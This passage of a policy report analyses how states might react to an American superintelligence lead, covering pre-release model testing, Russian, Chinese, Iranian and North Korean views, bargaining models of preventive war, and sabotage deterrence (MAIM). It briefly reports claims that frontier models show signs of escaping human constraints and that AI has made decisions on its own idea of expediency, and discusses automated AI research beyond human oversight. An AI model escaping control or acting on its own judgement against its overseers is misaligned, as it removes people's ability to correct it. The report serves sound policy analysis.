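The alarm continued after the order ended, but it narrowed to a dispute over who could examine new models before release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations did get access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises a Financial Times report that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a fear that only Washington would be able to review frontier models.

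For a government trying to judge a rival's progress, losing access to these early tests matters more than losing a commercial service for a few weeks. Any national AI strategy that relied on the institute for more than two years was "unserious", according to Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank.

Other evidence weighed against a general closure. At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, about three months after Anthropic first offered the EU access, though it still did not have Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not explain why it had left out the British institute, so the omission may have been a one-off decision rather than a policy.

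### Budgets and procurement

It is harder to find money that governments committed because of the order. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that Europeans felt "a desire to do something about it, whatever that is". Much of what commentators offer as a response was already under way:

- Britain had already set up its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund.
- The European Commission had announced its technology sovereignty package earlier in June, before the order.
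- The EU's InvestAI programme dates from February 2025, and France's PROQCIMA, which funds quantum computers, from 2024. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, lists both as signs that G7 members want technological independence, but argues that the order sped up a trend that was already there.

At Evian, Macron promised to increase funding for French AI. This is the clearest spending commitment made in response, but the Associated Press report gives no amount or date. Clemens Fuest, the president of the German economic institute ifo, called for more European data centres, chip factories and energy infrastructure, but he does not control a budget.

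A change in procurement rules would be better evidence than a speech. A health ministry might require every supplier of AI services to keep a second model ready, or a defence ministry might refuse to buy any system that a foreign government could switch off. None of the commitments above includes such a rule. However, a rule like this could easily escape public notice, so a lack of news coverage does not prove that officials changed nothing.

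It will also be hard to tell which spending the order prompted. Governments usually plan budgets months ahead, so any new money may not appear until the following year. By then, officials would have an incentive to cite the order in support of programmes they already wanted.

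## How Russia, China, Iran and North Korea view an American lead

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea can buy, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in any of the four. The June order therefore took away little that they still had. They have more reason than American allies to fear AI as a weapon, because each has to plan for a conflict with the United States.

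| Government | Does it think superintelligence is near? | What does it fear? | Can it catch up or rely on a partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Putin stresses how fast AI is becoming autonomous, but his reported remarks give no date for superintelligence | Mainly foreign control, and to some extent AI acting on its own | It wants its own models but relies partly on Chinese technology |
| China | A leading party journal takes the possibility seriously, while official plans focus on using AI in the economy | Both American restrictions and loss of control | It is trying to catch up with its own models and chips |
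| Iran | Unclear | Mainly American intentions | It wants its own systems, and its partners offer limited help |
| North Korea | Unclear | Mainly American intentions | It wants AI for its weapons, and Russia is its closest partner |

The evidence is good enough to compare Russia with China. The evidence on Iran and North Korea is mostly remarks about self-reliance and weapons, which do not reveal what their leaders think about superintelligence. All four governments control or heavily influence their press, so their statements show what leaders want people to hear.

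### Putin on AI and world power

In September 2017 Putin told Russian students that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world" (translation used in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*). This is close to what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage.

Putin returned to the subject on November 26, 2026, at AI Journey, an annual conference run by the Russian bank Sber. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) reports that he repeated the warning and reminded the audience that he had made it ten years earlier. But РБК's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) reports that he revised it, because even the newest models do not guarantee superiority unless people and autonomous systems work well together.

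Both accounts may be accurate, since Putin could have recalled his old line and then qualified it. If he still believes the 2017 version, an American lead is almost intolerable for Russia, but if he believes the revised one, Russia could offset part of the lead by using weaker models well. His behaviour fits the revised version slightly better, because Russia has not built a model near the frontier in the nine years since he first gave the warning, though it may have been unable to build one.

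Putin told a conference that models which only answered questions a couple of years ago had become the "brain" of agents that plan their work, use other devices and correct their own mistakes (РИА Новости's *ИИ вышел на качественно иной уровень автономности, заявил Путин* (2026)). He added that this growing autonomy could make AI a more powerful tool in human hands, for good or harm, including in war (РИА Новости's *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026)).

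Putin came closer to fearing the technology itself on October 1, at the Valdai Club, a forum for foreign-policy experts. According to Российская газета's *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026), he claimed that AI had already made decisions based on its own idea of what was expedient, in both civilian and military use. He expected algorithms to take on more responsibility but said nobody could stop technical progress.

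Putin's proposed response is moderate. РБК's *Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании ИИ* (2026) reports that he called for human control over AI agents and better protection of critical infrastructure, without excessive bans. Some specialists called October 2026 "Black October" because of a rise in cyberattacks that used AI. Russia has been less willing to discuss military AI at the United Nations. In December 2024, it and North Korea cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution on the subject. Russia preferred to keep the discussion in existing talks on autonomous weapons.

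### Foreign control and Russian models

The most consistent theme in Putin's remarks is foreign influence, a threat that a chatbot far short of superintelligence could pose. In 2023 he said that the West must not have a monopoly on AI and complained that some Western systems ignored or "cancelled" Russian language and culture (Reuters, *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly*, 2023). In 2025 he said language models could influence the views of whole nations and asked for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian ones (Bryanski, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, 2025).

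By November 2026 Putin was also worried about losing access. Infox.ru reports that he said nobody outside Russia should be able to press a button and make everything stop. Macron had made almost the same complaint in June. But Putin has another reason to talk about sovereignty, because the Kremlin can censor a Russian chatbot much more easily than an American one.

Putin said in a speech covered by RT's *Путин* (2026) that Russia will keep relying on its own foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular tasks. The best known in Russia are Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI, both of which Putin saw at the 2025 conference, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. Шилова's *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта». Главное* (2026) reports that he has also proposed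 extending the national AI strategy to 2036. A plan that long does not suggest that he expects someone to win the AI race within a year or two, but governments often write long plans whatever they expect.

Putin says that the best models keep getting more expensive (РИА Новости's *Путин заявил о росте стоимости передовых моделей ИИ* (2026)). He sees Russia's nuclear industry as its advantage because reactors can power data centres (Lenta.ru's *Путин назвал преимущество России при развитии ИИ* (2026)). But access to advanced chips is a more serious problem for Russia than electricity. Nvidia left the country in 2022, and sanctions force Russian buyers to use intermediaries, who charge more and cannot reliably supply the tens of thousands of matching chips that a frontier programme needs.

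China can supply some of what Russia lacks. At the end of 2024 Putin ordered the government and Sber to cooperate with China on AI. Some Russian developers were already using Chinese models. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its T-Pro model on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Sber trained GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch but used an architecture much like DeepSeek V3's.

Relying on open Chinese models does protect Russia from the button Putin described. But Russian companies will need newer models as the old ones fall behind, and Chinese companies could stop publishing them. Chips are a bigger obstacle. Huawei makes too few to meet China's demand, so Beijing has little reason to send many to Moscow. Russia can probably keep up with the models China releases for free but not surpass them.

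### Russia's nuclear deterrent

Russia has worried for decades that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could weaken its nuclear deterrent. Its nuclear doctrine, which Putin updated in November 2024, lists the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is enemy action against critical state or military facilities that would prevent Russia's nuclear forces from responding. The wording is broad enough to cover a cyberattack on command systems, whether or not the attacker used AI.

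An AI system that could find mobile launchers or break into command networks would therefore threaten something that Russia has said it might defend with nuclear weapons. But the doctrine's list of military dangers includes missile defences and attack drones, not AI. The connection to superintelligence is an inference by outside analysts rather than a declared Russian position, though a reasonable one, because Russian planners already fear the result that AI might help the United States achieve.

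### China's fear of losing control

Chinese officials have more to say about the technology itself. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

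*Qiushi*'s editors would be unlikely to print a warning like this if the leadership objected, though an essay there is not government policy. A Chinese standards body had already raised the concern in September 2025, when the second version of its AI safety framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The essay went further by presenting loss of control as a danger that is already visible.

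Beijing may not expect superintelligence soon. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in industry, science and public services. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chinese companies are more ambitious. A month later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal.

China also fears American intentions. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi told officials to recognise the gaps in Chinese AI, redouble their efforts and become self-reliant. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. China's fear of the United States gives it a reason to catch up quickly, while its fear of the technology gives it a reason to slow down.

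### Would China rather follow?

Mueller suggests that Beijing might prefer to be a fast follower, letting the United States reach AGI first and then catching up quickly. A follower can avoid the leader's dead ends and copy methods that work. It can also watch for accidents before running the same risks, unless the first accident harms everyone. China's open-weight developers already show how this can work by staying only months behind the best American models.

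Following works only if the first country to build superintelligence does not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose that racing would leave China 1 unit worse off than following, that American domination would leave it 100 units worse off, and that racing would cut the chance of the United States getting there first by ten percentage points. If Beijing saw a 5% chance that getting there first would be decisive, racing would reduce its expected loss by 0.1 × 0.05 × 100, or 0.5 units. That is less than the 1 unit China would lose by racing, so it should follow. If Beijing put the chance at 20%, racing would reduce its expected loss by 2 units, so it should race.

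But China may not have enough chips to improve its odds that much. If racing cut the American chance by only three points, China would avoid a loss of 0.6 units even at the 20% estimate, and should again follow. A Chinese government might follow because it doubts that coming first matters, or because it fears losing but does not expect to win. The two cases would look much the same from Washington, but a government that feared losing would have far more reason to try to slow the United States down.

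China's treatment of Nvidia is some evidence for the calmer view. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying certain Nvidia chips that the United States allowed them to have. A government that thought the race would end within a year or two would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing chose to protect its own chip industry, which will benefit China only if the competition lasts. But regulators also said they were worried about backdoors in the chips, so distrust of the United States may explain part of the decision.

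China's behaviour once it had plenty of chips would be a clearer test. If it still put most of them into everyday applications, Mueller's interpretation would look much stronger. For now, China is short of hardware whether its government wants to lead or is content to follow.

### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi discussed AI in November 2026 in Shenzhen, the host city of that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump said after the November talks that both leaders agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

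The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The nearest precedent was in writing but covered only nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden both affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them.

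The talks show that both leaders find it useful to be seen worrying about loss of control. They are weak evidence of how worried either leader is, since neither accepted a limit that another country could check. A country that is behind also has a selfish reason to favour guardrails, because anything that slows both countries equally gives it more time to develop its own chips.

Putin played a smaller part. He met Trump and Xi on November 19 and said afterwards that the three had discussed the opportunities and threats of AI (Парламентская газета, *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне*, 2026). A week later he said that the APEC summit had also covered broad international cooperation on using AI (ПРАЙМ, *Путин рассказал, что на саммите АТЭС обсуждалось сотрудничество в области ИИ*, 2026). He has called the three-way meeting a page in the history of diplomacy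 (Вести.ru, *Путин объяснил историческое значение трехстороннего саммита в Шэньчжэне*).

The meeting gave Russia a higher status in AI diplomacy than its models justify. Putin was probably there because of Russia's nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine. The dialogue and incident channel announced in September involve only the United States and China, so Russia could learn of an AI emergency from Beijing.

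### Iran

Iran has already fought an opponent with frontier AI. American forces used Anthropic's model in their operations there in 2026, so Iran's leaders can see American AI as a threat even if they do not believe in superintelligence.

The clearest official statement came in August 2024, when Ali Khamenei, as supreme leader, told the cabinet that it was not enough for Iran to use AI and that it had to master the technology's deeper layers. He predicted that powerful countries would set up an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that others would then need its permission. He feared the people who would control AI rather than AI escaping control. After decades of disputes over its nuclear programme, Iran might well see an international safety regime as another way to keep it weak.

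In March 2025 Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform, built on open-source software and meant to keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. Iranian commanders have also said that some of their missiles and drones use AI. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, and "AI" in a missile may mean little more than software that adjusts the missile's route.

Iran's use of AI in hacking is better documented. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google found that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other government-backed hackers it tracked. They used it to research targets and software flaws and to write deceptive messages. Google concluded that the model made hackers more productive but did not give them new abilities. That conclusion predates the much more capable hacking models of 2026, so it is weak evidence of what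 Iran could do with a current open-weight model.

Iran cannot manufacture advanced chips, sanctions make them hard to buy, and the country has frequent power shortages. Smuggling and open-weight models help with small systems, but no plausible amount of smuggling would support a frontier programme. Iran's partners also offer limited military support. Its 2025 treaty with Russia contains no promise of mutual defence, and neither Russia nor China sent forces when Israel and the United States bombed Iran that June. Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf during the 2026 war do not reveal its view of superintelligence, because a country at war has ordinary reasons to damage the infrastructure of its enemy's partners.

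### North Korea

Kim Jong Un mostly discusses AI as part of a weapon. In March 2025 he watched tests of attack drones that state media described as equipped with AI, and said that drones and AI should be a top priority in modernising the armed forces. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2024 study published by the specialist site 38 North, describes work on wargaming and on monitoring nuclear reactors. These projects are far from superintelligence, and they do not show whether Kim expects anyone else to build it.

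North Korea's fear of a surprise attack is much better documented. A September 2022 law orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law does not require AI to make the launch decision, and nobody outside the country knows how officers would carry it out. But the law shows that Kim already fears an attack on his command system, which makes North Korea an obvious candidate for the hasty retaliation that Rendall and colleagues warn about.

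North Korea has gained from American AI despite sanctions. Its government earns money by placing programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. These workers used to need years of training, which limited how many the government could place. Anthropic found in an August 2025 threat report that North Koreans with poor English and little technical skill were using Claude to pass job interviews and then do the work. Their wages help pay for North Korea's weapons.

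Doing the same with its own systems would be much harder. Since 2017, UN sanctions have banned the sale of computers and other electronics to North Korea. Russia voted for those sanctions but has since weakened them, and in 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored violations. The partnership treaty that Putin and Kim signed that June names AI as one area of scientific cooperation. But Russia is short of chips, so it can more easily give North Korea drone designs and battlefield experience than computing power.

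## When fear leads to preventive attack or sabotage

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence might try to stop it by force. But war destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that one reason governments fail to reach such a settlement is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot bind itself to honour today's terms. Its rival may therefore fight now, even if it expects no attack, to avoid having to accept worse terms later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several other supposed causes of war to large, rapid shifts in power.

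### When no peaceful bargain can hold

Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year. The declining state would win a war with probability p if it fought now and q if it fought next year. The balance of power does not change after that. The winner keeps the whole benefit permanently. Each state values next year's benefit at d times this year's, so the full stream is worth 1/(1 − d), or ten years' benefit if d is 0.9. War leaves the declining state worse off by c and the rising state worse off by k.

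By fighting now, the declining state can expect

p/(1 − d) − c.

If it waits, the most it can get this year is the entire benefit, 1. From next year, the rising state will accept no less than it could gain by fighting, which is (1 − q)/(1 − d) − k. That leaves at most q/(1 − d) + k for the declining state, and this is worth only d times as much today because it comes a year later. War therefore beats even the most generous peace if

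p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d[q/(1 − d) + k].

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

p − dq > (1 − d)(1 + c + dk).

The left side is large when the declining state is strong now and will soon be weak. The right side grows with the costs of war. With d at 0.9, four cases show how the two compare:

| p | q | Cost to each side | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.455 | 0.29 | War |
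| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.455 | 0.48 | A bargain is possible |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.29 | A bargain is possible |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.29 | A bargain is possible |

The peace in the second case is fragile because it depends on the rising state giving up everything it saves by avoiding war. If the rising state instead offered the declining state nothing next year, the declining state would get at most 1 from peace but 3 from war, so it would fight.

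In the third case, the fall from 0.5 to 0.05 takes nine years instead of one, and the two states could find a bargain every year. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence arrives in a sudden jump or in many steps.

The fourth case is closest to the position of most states outside the lead. The state has only a 10% chance of winning, so war is worth at most one year's benefit to it, and the rival could match that by handing over this year's benefit. Any losses from fighting then rule out war. This holds even if domination would be far worse than getting nothing, because fighting would usually just bring domination forward. States that are already weak may therefore have the least to gain from fighting over superintelligence, even if they fear it most.

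Strong states also avoid war when both would lose too much by fighting. If each side would lose five years' benefit, no shift in power is large enough to cause war when the discount factor, d, is 0.9. Nuclear weapons probably raise the losses well past that point, as long as the weapons can survive a first strike. But leaders who care more about the distant future will accept greater losses. When d is 0.99, war remains possible until each side would lose about 50 years' benefit.

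The model takes the shift in power as given, but a government or company chooses to build a frontier programme. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied such choices in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If rivals can see a military investment clearly, the threat of attack deters it without a war. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to build in secret, and its rivals may attack on weak evidence. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not arming. They used the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their example.

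*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the commitment problem to argue against a US race to superintelligence. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, the United States has a reason to build it first, but its rivals have an equally strong reason to stop the United States from doing so. The assumption used to justify racing therefore also implies that racing raises the risk of war.

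### Why sabotage needs a different calculation

Sabotage would not win a war or settle the dispute for good. At best it buys time, and a government may hope to deny having done it. A saboteur therefore has to weigh four things: the chance of success (s), the value of the delay (B), the chance of exposure (e) and the cost of retaliation (R). Leaving aside the cost of the operation itself, sabotage is worthwhile if

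sB > eR.

The value of the delay depends on what the saboteur can do with it. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units when its rival succeeds, and again discounts future losses by a tenth per year. If nothing else changes, a six-month delay is worth only about 5 units, because the loss still happens. If the operation has a 50% chance of success and a 20% chance of exposure, it would be a mistake if retaliation would do more than about 13 units of harm. But if the government could use those six months to cut its chance of suffering the loss from 100% to 90%, the delay would be worth nearly 15 units, and the government could tolerate retaliation of up to about 37.

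Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American programme, because Russia cannot compete in AI any other way. However, a single act of sabotage would help China more. China could use a six-month delay to make chips and train models, while Russia would probably be about as far behind at the end as at the beginning. Russia would need to repeat the sabotage indefinitely or use the time to negotiate, and each new operation would increase the risk of exposure.

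The best-known sabotage of a weapons programme shows how hard these quantities are to estimate. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged perhaps a thousand centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's programme range from almost no time to about two years. The worm also spread to computers in many other countries. Iran did not respond with force, although American officials blamed it for later cyberattacks on American banks. A weak state that sabotaged an American AI company could not count on such a mild response.

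### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower can attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to act before a rival's project succeeds.

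A worried state would carry out its threats in stages, starting with spying and covert interference, then launching open cyberattacks, and physically attacking data centres only if those failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, because frontier training depends on large, vulnerable sites. To make the situation more stable, they want rivals to explain in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and develop ways to check what the chips are doing.

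In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety reply to critics of MAIM. They argue that many of the objections are to a race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM itself, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make rivals nervous whether or not anyone adopted it. They add that agreed steps would at least give rivals options short of war. They also predict that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models.

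The bargaining model gives reasons to doubt that prediction. If Russia expected to lose a conventional war with the United States, it would gain little from starting one, and a nuclear war would do it far more harm than any plausible prize could justify. The prediction fits the model better if Russian leaders think a limited nuclear threat would make the United States stop. Even then, Russia would be competing over who would accept more risk, which it could do without starting a war.

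### Can rivals see the danger and agree where it starts?

MAIM requires a state to notice a dangerous project in time and leave harmless ones alone. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. A state can also underestimate a rival's progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had improved its methods and needed less hardware than American companies.

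False alarms could be common. The hypothetical government that reached a 46% belief after two warning signs would be wrong more than half the time if it acted at that point. Better spying would help, but an agent who finds out how close a rival is may also be able to steal its methods. The rival cannot easily tell monitoring from theft, and might treat both as part of an attempt to overtake it.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch to show others when to respond, so a leading state could advance in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an "intelligence recursion" as the threshold, meaning AI research that runs without people. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react.

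The threshold is clear in principle, but a developer could approach it gradually by letting AI do a little more of the research each month. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be under way, because AI engineering now relies so much on coding agents. An outsider would have to know whether people still made the important decisions, which is among the hardest things to observe.

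Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague thresholds can still deter. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands an exact threshold, but a blackout is unmistakable, whereas the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened at all in AI research. A treaty could define the threshold, and one proposed treaty has a self-defence clause, but the parties would still need a way to detect a breach.

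### Would the threat deter anyone?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises a more basic problem. A state that stops its programme is about as badly off as if a rival had destroyed it, since it loses the programme either way, so it may as well carry on and hope the programme survives.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to the leading state, and its rivals have a 60% chance of stopping it. If the leading state loses only the programme when it is stopped, racing is worth 40 on average and halting is worth nothing. To make halting the better choice, the rivals would have to inflict additional damage worth about 67 whenever they succeeded. That much damage would look much more like war than sabotage. But if halting brought a mutual slowdown worth 30 to the leading state, additional damage of about 17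 would be enough. MAIM is therefore much more plausible as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, and present deterrence as a route to agreements that states can verify and enforce.

The threat of retaliation can also deter a saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer a risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. The RAND team feared that the two superpowers would watch each other so closely and anxiously that they would end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

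Michael Mazarr, one of the three, has since proposed an alternative to threats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so no single moment would give one country complete superiority. He also doubts that either superpower could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's programmes, watch each other closely, and make their societies harder to damage.

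If Mazarr is right that power will shift slowly, the bargaining model supports his argument, because the states could make a new deal each year. But the promises he proposes would be weakest if AI research suddenly accelerated, which is when they would matter most. A state that had promised not to attack would then face the original commitment problem with less time to respond.

Mazarr and Hendrycks also disagree about whether data centres should be easy to attack. Mazarr wants to disperse and harden them, and Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy hardening as a drastic escalation. Finished defences probably discourage attack, but the dangerous time is while they are being built. If a rival's chance of a successful attack is 50% this year and will be 10% next year, the rival has a strong reason to strike this year.

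Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and, if it does, a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance of the outcome that MAIM predicts. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that the threat could fail dangerously even if China is willing to carry it out.

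### Who would attack whom?

The most systematic study of preventive war over AGI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. It examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from gaining one. Both findings appear in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

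Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*):

- the nature of the expected shift in power, including how fast and lasting it is
- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether through war or through excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

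The first three correspond roughly to the terms in the bargaining model. The fourth matters because a shift in power is much less frightening if the stronger state is unlikely to exploit it. Japan could lose a great deal of relative power to the United States without expecting an American attack. Iran would expect the worst, but it has few ways to stop an American programme and would suffer heavily for trying. China is the most likely attacker on these criteria because it combines serious distrust with real military and cyber power, though even China could hope to catch up instead.

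The model also suggests why a monopolist might be more dangerous than its challengers. Suppose the first state with AGI would win a war with probability 0.9 now, but only 0.5 after a rival caught up. With war costs of 1 on each side and d at 0.9, the left side of the condition is 0.45 and the right side 0.29, so no bargain holds. The monopolist stands to lose its lead and is strong enough to fight for it. A rival with a secure second strike could still make an attack too destructive to be worthwhile. A middle power that built its own frontier programme without a secure second strike would be an easier target, and might have more reason to fear an attack than to launch one.

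In the best historical parallels, the United States was much stronger than a rival seeking nuclear weapons and did not attack. During its four-year nuclear monopoly, some Americans argued for war with the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but Harry Truman rejected the idea. In 1963 John F. Kennedy's government considered action against China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow, which showed no interest. China tested a bomb the next year.

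Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark infers that war over AI will depend largely on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", or convinced that the technology is enormously powerful. But even a leader who is certain that American superintelligence would be disastrous may be unable to prevent it by attacking.

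In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that states would go to war. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either superpower fighting a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. The first reason weakened in November, when the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal warned of an intelligence explosion. The other two do not depend on what leaders believe about AI.

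They also describe how these doubts could prove wrong. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a serious risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed. Leaders might take such a risk again if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The crisis does suggest how much risk governments will take, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Aerial photographs also showed the Soviet missiles in Cuba, whereas an intelligence explosion might look like ordinary activity in a data centre.

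Taiwan is a more immediate danger because it is a centre of chip production that China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. A government would not need to accept any theory about superintelligence to go to war over Taiwan, since the dispute is much older than the race.

### What happened when states attacked nuclear programmes

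Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for attacks on frontier AI, since both kinds of programme can threaten a sudden shift in power. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000 in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They found three conditions that made a state more likely to attack another's programme or seriously consider it: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state building the bomb, and sharply different foreign-policy interests.

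Russia, Iran and North Korea all have sharply different interests from the United States, and Iran and North Korea have also fought it. France and Japan are democracies whose interests don't differ sharply from America's, though Japan fought the United States until 1945. But the study counts attacks that governments only considered as well as those they carried out, so it is better evidence of who feels threatened than of who will act. Several of the actual attacks also happened during wars that had begun for other reasons, such as the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s.

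| Target | Attack | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a secret weapons programme, using a slower technical route |
| Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished reactor at al-Kibar | Syria cleared the site and is not known to have rebuilt it |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants and other sites | Iran limited inspections, and inspectors could no longer account for its highly enriched uranium |

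Osirak is the most disputed case. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, uses Iraqi sources to show that the raid forced Iraq onto a more difficult route to a bomb but also convinced Saddam Hussein's government to start its first serious weapons programme. Iraq may have been only a few years from a weapon when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the work. An attack can therefore delay a programme while making its owner more determined.

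The Syrian raid was more successful. Syria had one vital reactor and relied on North Korean help to build it, so the loss was hard to repair. Israel also did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018, which let Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating without losing as much face. This somewhat supports the idea that deniable attacks are less likely to escalate, although Syria was also too weak to have much hope of success in a war with Israel.

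Iran had several nuclear sites, trained scientists and a deeply buried enrichment plant. American estimates of how long the 2025 bombing delayed its nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Nobody outside Iran could be sure where all its uranium was. The United States was at war with Iran again within a year, so the first attack did not bring a lasting settlement.

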